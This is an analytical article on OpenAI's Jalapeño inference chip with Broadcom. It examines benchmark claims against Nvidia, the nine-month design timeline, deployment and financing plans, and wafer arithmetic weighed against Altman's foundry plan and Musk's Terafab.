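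OpenAI supplied all the Jalapeño results. Shan and colleagues watched InferenceX runs in the lab and confirmed that the chip did as well as Nvidia's on a standard set of maths problems, but they did not run the full suite. They also thought the test was easy. AI agents work through long sessions of many steps, which strain parts of the system that a single prompt and answer do not, and OpenAI had no results on SemiAnalysis's benchmark for that kind of work.

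Nvidia's scores depend on software too. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that one server of Blackwell B200 chips, running a program called TileRT, reached up to 500 tokens a second for one user on a 744-billion-parameter model. That is about three times the speed of a GB300 system with the usual software. OpenAI's tests didn't include that model, but the result suggests better software could close a good part of the gap in the last column.

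The table also leaves out speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. ServeTheHome reports that when the GB300 used it on DeepSeek R1 and Jalapeño did not, Jalapeño's lead fell to 1.5 times on throughput per kilowatt and 2.2 times on request completion time. OpenAI expects the technique to make Jalapeño three to five times faster at the same efficiency, but has not yet demonstrated this.

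Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, also uses HBM4 and was starting to reach customers in August 2026, when OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues called the Blackwell comparison "somewhat incomplete and unfair" and compared Jalapeño with the Rubin results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave had published in July. Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt, even though Rubin was using speculative decoding and Jalapeño was not. The two produced about the same number per dollar. Both sets of results are early, so the ranking could change as the software improves, but it is unusual for a company's first chip to keep up with Rubin. Microsoft and Meta had struggled for years to produce satisfactory chips of their own.

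### Did it take nine months?

OpenAI says it went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and believes that no advanced high-performance chip has had a faster development cycle. Broadcom (2026) writes only that it "may be the fastest" in its version of the same announcement. Both versions also include the summary line "from design to production in nine months", which is wrong by their own account because a chip at tape-out has not yet been manufactured.

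The collaboration is much older than nine months. In October 2024, Bloomberg's sources said that OpenAI had been planning a chip for about a year (IEEE ComSoc, *OpenAI to design “inference AI” chip with Broadcom and TSMC*, 2024). Altman said in October 2025 that the work with Broadcom had gone on for 18 months (Bass and Ghaffary, *OpenAI-Broadcom agreement sends shares of chipmaker soaring*, 2025), which puts the start around April 2024. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring, in mid-2024, to tape-out.

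OpenAI's slides at Hot Chips resolve most of this. They date the architecture concept to late 2024 and count the nine months from the "initial RTL", the code that describes what a chip's circuits do on each clock tick. Counting back from November 2025 puts that start in about February 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a Reuters report from the same month that the design was nearly final. Reuters's sources may have been optimistic or may have meant the architecture, or OpenAI may have reworked the design afterwards.

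So the claim holds for one stage of the work. *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, by Futurum Group, an analyst firm that works for technology companies, says that 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out counts as fast for a chip of this class. The comparable figure for Jalapeño is about 12 months from the concept, or 16 from the first hiring. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reported that OpenAI had halved typical development times. That is true if 12 months is compared with 24, but comparing 16 months with 18 gives a saving of a ninth.

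AI models did some of the work, mostly the slow and repetitive parts. Ho has described engineers running hundreds of agents overnight on verification (checking that the design does what it should), timing and reducing circuit area. The agents read the logs, look for the fault, change the settings and try again. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "massive area reductions" and of optimisations that would have taken human designers weeks, according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. OpenAI later gave SemiAnalysis figures for area reductions of 10 per cent in the matrix engine and 8 per cent in another block of arithmetic units. These savings are useful on a chip about as large as a fab can print in one piece, but "massive" overstates them.

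The models may have mattered more for the software. A new chip needs kernels, the small programs that carry out each step of a model, and writing good ones by hand is slow. OpenAI used Codex to get the three models in the table running fast within two months, although it had not planned to support them. On selected parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. By November 2026, OpenAI was also applying its chip-design approach to AMD's hardware.

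Nobody has published how many months the models saved. Broadcom's experience probably saved some time too, since the company had spent a decade learning to package chips like this one, much of it on Google's TPUs. Futurum Group suggests watching whether the second generation, which OpenAI described in August as deep in development, reaches tape-out faster than the first.

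## How far does the chip meet the shortage that the foundry plan was meant to solve?

A custom chip can reduce OpenAI's spending and dependence on Nvidia, but it doesn't increase the number of wafers the world's fabs can process. TSMC makes Jalapeño on the same 3-nanometre process as Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and the chip needs advanced packaging and memory that other buyers also want. Altman wanted the foundry plan to ease the shortage by adding capacity, whereas Jalapeño makes OpenAI one more buyer waiting for the capacity that exists.

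Jalapeño may get more out of each wafer, though. In OpenAI's tests, it produced about 1.5 to 1.7 times as much output as Nvidia's GB300 for each large die (a piece of silicon cut from the wafer). But Shan and colleagues put one Rubin die at 17.5 petaFLOPS and Jalapeño's at 13.4, although the two are similar in area and made on the same process. In 2023 Altman was complaining about a shortage of chips, but OpenAI is now shorter of electricity than of chips, so it designed Jalapeño for output per watt.

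### Where deployment stands

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in June 2026 that Broadcom was contractually committed to deploying 1.3 GW of OpenAI's chips in 2027 (MarketBeat, *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*). In September he said that Broadcom had begun shipping Jalapeño and that the 1.3 GW was on track. He expected more than 5 GW in 2028, including the chip's successor, which was close to tape-out (StatementDog, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*). If both years go to plan, less than 4 GW of the 10 GW agreement will be left for 2029.

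The shipments were probably small. A week before Tan spoke, Shan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had only engineering samples. They expected production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of the output at the end of the year, and said OpenAI's next goal was 100 megawatts. OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of 2026, and Axios reported that it expected only a limited number of systems that year. Under the agreement, deployment was to start in the second half of 2026, so even a few racks in December would be on time. But if most of the chips arrive in late 2027, they will do little to relieve a shortage before 2028.

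ANI's *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026) named Microsoft as one of the data-centre partners. On 1 December, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its 'Jalapeño' AI Chips* reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI was negotiating to put about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre leased from SoftBank-controlled SB Energy. Faisal's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips* (2026) places the site near Austin, Texas, and adds that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The 300 megawatts would be less than a quarter of the volume planned for 2027, and a month before that year began, OpenAI was apparently still deciding where to install them.

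OpenAI has not published Jalapeño's share of its computing. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, its finance chief, Friar (2026), calls Microsoft's computing and Nvidia's chips "foundational" and lists Broadcom among newer partners such as AMD, Cerebras, Amazon's cloud business and Oracle. The announcements of autumn 2025 give only a rough guide to the share. OpenAI then had a letter of intent for 10 GW of Nvidia systems and an agreement for 6 GW of AMD's, as well as the 10 GW with Broadcom. If all three were completed in full, Broadcom's part would be 38 per cent of the combined 26 GW.

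For now, Jalapeño meets almost none of the shortage. The planned 1.3 GW is large compared with the total capacity of about 1.9 GW that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025, but that total will be much larger by the time the chips are running. TechInsights expects OpenAI to keep relying on Nvidia for training and to use Jalapeño for new or heavily used models, where the savings are largest. It also thinks the chip will help OpenAI bargain with Nvidia, which could be useful even while Jalapeño handles very little of the work.

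### Who pays

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, a competitor that is also a Broadcom customer, has the cash to buy chips by the gigawatt. In June 2026 Broadcom set up a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, meant to fund more than 20 GW of computing for the two companies by the end of 2028. Outside investors put up the money and take on the assets. Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, said the aim was to cover the difference between the labs' "current cash flow" and what they have to spend up front.

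The first $35 billion went to a 1 GW deployment for Anthropic. Broadcom described no equivalent sum for OpenAI on the September call. At the same price per gigawatt, the 1.3 GW planned for 2027 would need about $45 billion.

Broadcom may also give investors a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover some of the shortfall if the equipment turns out to be worth less than expected. Thuener called such guarantees "modest" and low-risk. An analyst on the call put Broadcom's maximum exposure on the first deal at about $29 billion, and she said the figures for that deal still held. That is more than 80 per cent of $35 billion, which is hard to describe as modest even though nobody expects Broadcom to lose that much.

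A guarantee of this kind would be riskier for Jalapeño than for the chips in the Anthropic deal, which are Google TPUs that at least two large companies already use. Jalapeño is a chip for one customer, and if OpenAI stopped paying, the owners would have to find somebody else willing to write software for it. Tan counters that a lab could earn $30 billion a year from each gigawatt. If he is right, the investors have little to worry about. Under the foundry plan, nobody settled who would lose money if demand fell short. In the Anthropic deal, Broadcom bears a large part of that risk and also sells the chips.

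### How many wafers does a gigawatt take?

Each pair of racks draws 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts for every 700-watt chip, including switches and ordinary processors. If cooling and electrical losses add another fifth, each chip needs 1,500 watts, and 1 GW can power about 667,000 chips.

The chip's main die is about as large as a fab can print in one piece, and that limit is 858 square millimetres. Around 60 such dies fit on a wafer. If 70 per cent are usable, a wafer yields 42 chips, and 1 GW takes about 16,000 wafers. That yield is plausible because the design tolerates some faulty cores.

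The fab here is the hypothetical one from the utilisation example, which costs $20 billion and processes 25,000 wafers a month. TSMC's largest sites group several fabs together and process 100,000 or more a month.

| Deployment | Chips | Wafers | Months of one fab's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 GW (the SB Energy talks) | 200,000 | 4,800 | 0.2 |
| 1.3 GW (planned for 2027) | 867,000 | 20,600 | 0.8 |
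| 10 GW (the whole agreement) | 6.7 million | 159,000 | 6.3 |

One fab could make the main dies for the entire Broadcom agreement in just over six months, or in eleven months if only 40 per cent of the dies were usable.

Thirty-six such fabs would make enough dies each year for about 680 GW of computing, while the whole United States uses a little under 500 GW of electricity on average. At $20 billion each, the fabs would have cost $0.72 trillion, leaving about $6.3 trillion of the $7 trillion. At OpenAI's 2024 estimate of $100 billion for a 5 GW data centre, the remainder would have bought about 314 GW of data centres, which the fabs would have filled in about five and a half months. Altman may have meant many of the fabs for memory and other kinds of chip. If he didn't, the plan would have produced far more chips than the remaining money could house.

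Memory would certainly have needed a lot of fabs. ServeTheHome reports that Jalapeño has 216 GiB of HBM4, which works out at six stacks of twelve memory dies, or 72 dies per chip. Assuming a memory wafer yields 300 usable dies, 1 GW needs 160,000 memory wafers, ten times as many as for the main dies. Those wafers come from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, not TSMC. The example also leaves out packaging, the small die that handles Jalapeño's connections, the switches, and every other buyer. Anthropic alone expects to take 5 GW of Broadcom-supplied TPUs in 2027, nearly four times OpenAI's volume.

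TSMC and its customers also face very different costs. At the $20,000 a wafer assumed earlier, the wafers for 1 GW cost about $320 million. An analyst on the September call calculated Broadcom's revenue at $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, so the wafers would be about 3 per cent of what Broadcom charges. Doubling their price would matter little to an AI company, but TSMC has to spend the $20 billion on the fab before it sells any of them. This helps explain why customers kept asking for more fabs than TSMC wanted to build.

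### Was TSMC too cautious?

Demand exceeded what TSMC had planned for. C.C. Wei said in November 2025 that its advanced capacity was not enough for its big customers. TSMC spent about $41 billion on plant and equipment that year, up from roughly $30 billion in 2024. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year. Wei told analysts he was nervous about spending that much and had checked with his customers' own customers that the demand was real.

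Statements by Broadcom, a large TSMC customer, suggest that supply tightened during 2026. In December 2025 the company saw no obvious bottleneck in 2- and 3-nanometre capacity, according to the summary in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In June 2026 Tan said Broadcom had secured its wafers and HBM for 2026 and 2027 and was working on the two years after that. By September, demand for 2027 exceeded the supply Broadcom had secured, though that supply was enough to double its AI revenue to $115 billion.

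Altman may have been right when he said in early 2024 that the industry had to start at once to have enough chips near the end of the decade. Two and a half years later, Broadcom was still negotiating for wafers for 2028 and 2029, when fabs begun in 2024 would have been reaching volume production. TSMC is now investing nearly twice as much as in 2024, which is some evidence against its earlier forecasts.

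The other reading is that the industry expanded without him, by about as much as it could use. Tan told analysts that his six AI customers wanted roughly 30 GW over 2027 and 2028. If their chips needed as many wafers per gigawatt as Jalapeño, that would take about 476,000 wafers. The fab in the example would process 600,000 in two years, so one fab could make the main dies for all six customers. If the rest of the world needed ten times as much, that would take about eight more fabs. The estimate is crude because some of these chips use more silicon per watt than Jalapeño, but it would have to be too low by a factor of four or five to justify thirty-six fabs.

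Wafers also aren't the only thing in short supply. Tan listed substrates (the layered boards on which packaged chips sit) and HBM beside them, and Broadcom is opening a plant in Singapore to make its own substrates. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* adds that customers may be unable to install chips on time because they lack memory or because their buildings aren't finished. Electricity is limited too, so even with thirty-six more fabs, OpenAI might have had chips it couldn't power. In November 2026 Texas issued a permit for a gas plant of almost 2.6 GW at a campus under construction for OpenAI, according to Thomas's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (2026). An earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs.

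TSMC seems to have underestimated demand but still been right that 36 fabs were too many. Even at its 2026 rate of spending, TSMC would need about thirteen years of its budget to pay for 36 fabs at $20 billion each. Altman judged the direction of demand better than he judged how much of the new money should go into fabs.

### What survived of the plan

OpenAI kept the data-centre part of the plan, which accounted for most of the $7 trillion. In November 2025 Altman said that OpenAI alone had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, a fifth of that sum. This is only just consistent with its spokeswoman's denial, about a year earlier, that the company was considering multitrillion-dollar projects.

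The figure has since become harder to pin down. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. That covers a shorter period, so OpenAI hasn't necessarily cancelled anything, but it is a much more restrained number to give prospective investors. TechInsights gives the same $600 billion as the possible size of OpenAI's partnership with Nvidia alone. It may be describing a different agreement, or it may have attributed the total to one supplier. Meanwhile, the sites keep getting bigger. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, which equals the capacity of the whole Broadcom agreement (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

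OpenAI has also gone back to the Korean chipmakers that Altman approached in 2024. In October 2025 Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply memory for its data centres, with a target of 900,000 wafers a month. By the estimate above, the memory for 10 GW of Jalapeños would take less than two months to make at that rate, so the target seems to cover far more than OpenAI's own chip.

A statement in September 2026 extended OpenAI's cooperation with Samsung to chip research and production. According to Shan and colleagues, Samsung probably already makes Jalapeño's HBM, so "production" may just mean more of it. It could also mean that Samsung, which has a foundry business, would manufacture a later OpenAI chip. That would matter more, because it would give OpenAI a supplier of advanced wafers other than TSMC. OpenAI would not have to pay for a fab in either case.

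### Musk's Terafab

Elon Musk now proposes to build chip factories, as Altman once did. He told Tesla's shareholders in November 2025 that even in the best case his suppliers would not make enough chips for him, and that Tesla would probably have to build a giant fab of its own, the Terafab. He talked of starting at 100,000 wafers a month and eventually reaching a million. A million a month would equal the output of forty of the fabs in the example, so Musk's ambition is about as large as Altman's was.

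The two plans differ in who would run the fabs and who would use the chips. Musk proposed to start building before naming an operator, so TSMC could not veto his plan as it could Altman's, but he would not have TSMC's engineers either. Intel said in April 2026 that it would join the project, which gives Musk a partner that knows how to run an advanced fab, though Intel has spent years trying to catch up with TSMC. Musk's companies would also use the chips themselves, in cars, robots and data centres. The project would therefore depend less on outside customers, but demand would have to be enormous to use a million wafers a month.

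Wei was more polite about this than he had been about Altman. He replied in 2026 that there are no shortcuts, and that a new fab takes two or three years to build and another year or two to bring up to volume. On that schedule, a Terafab begun in 2026 would reach volume between 2029 and 2031, and TSMC will be adding capacity in the meantime.
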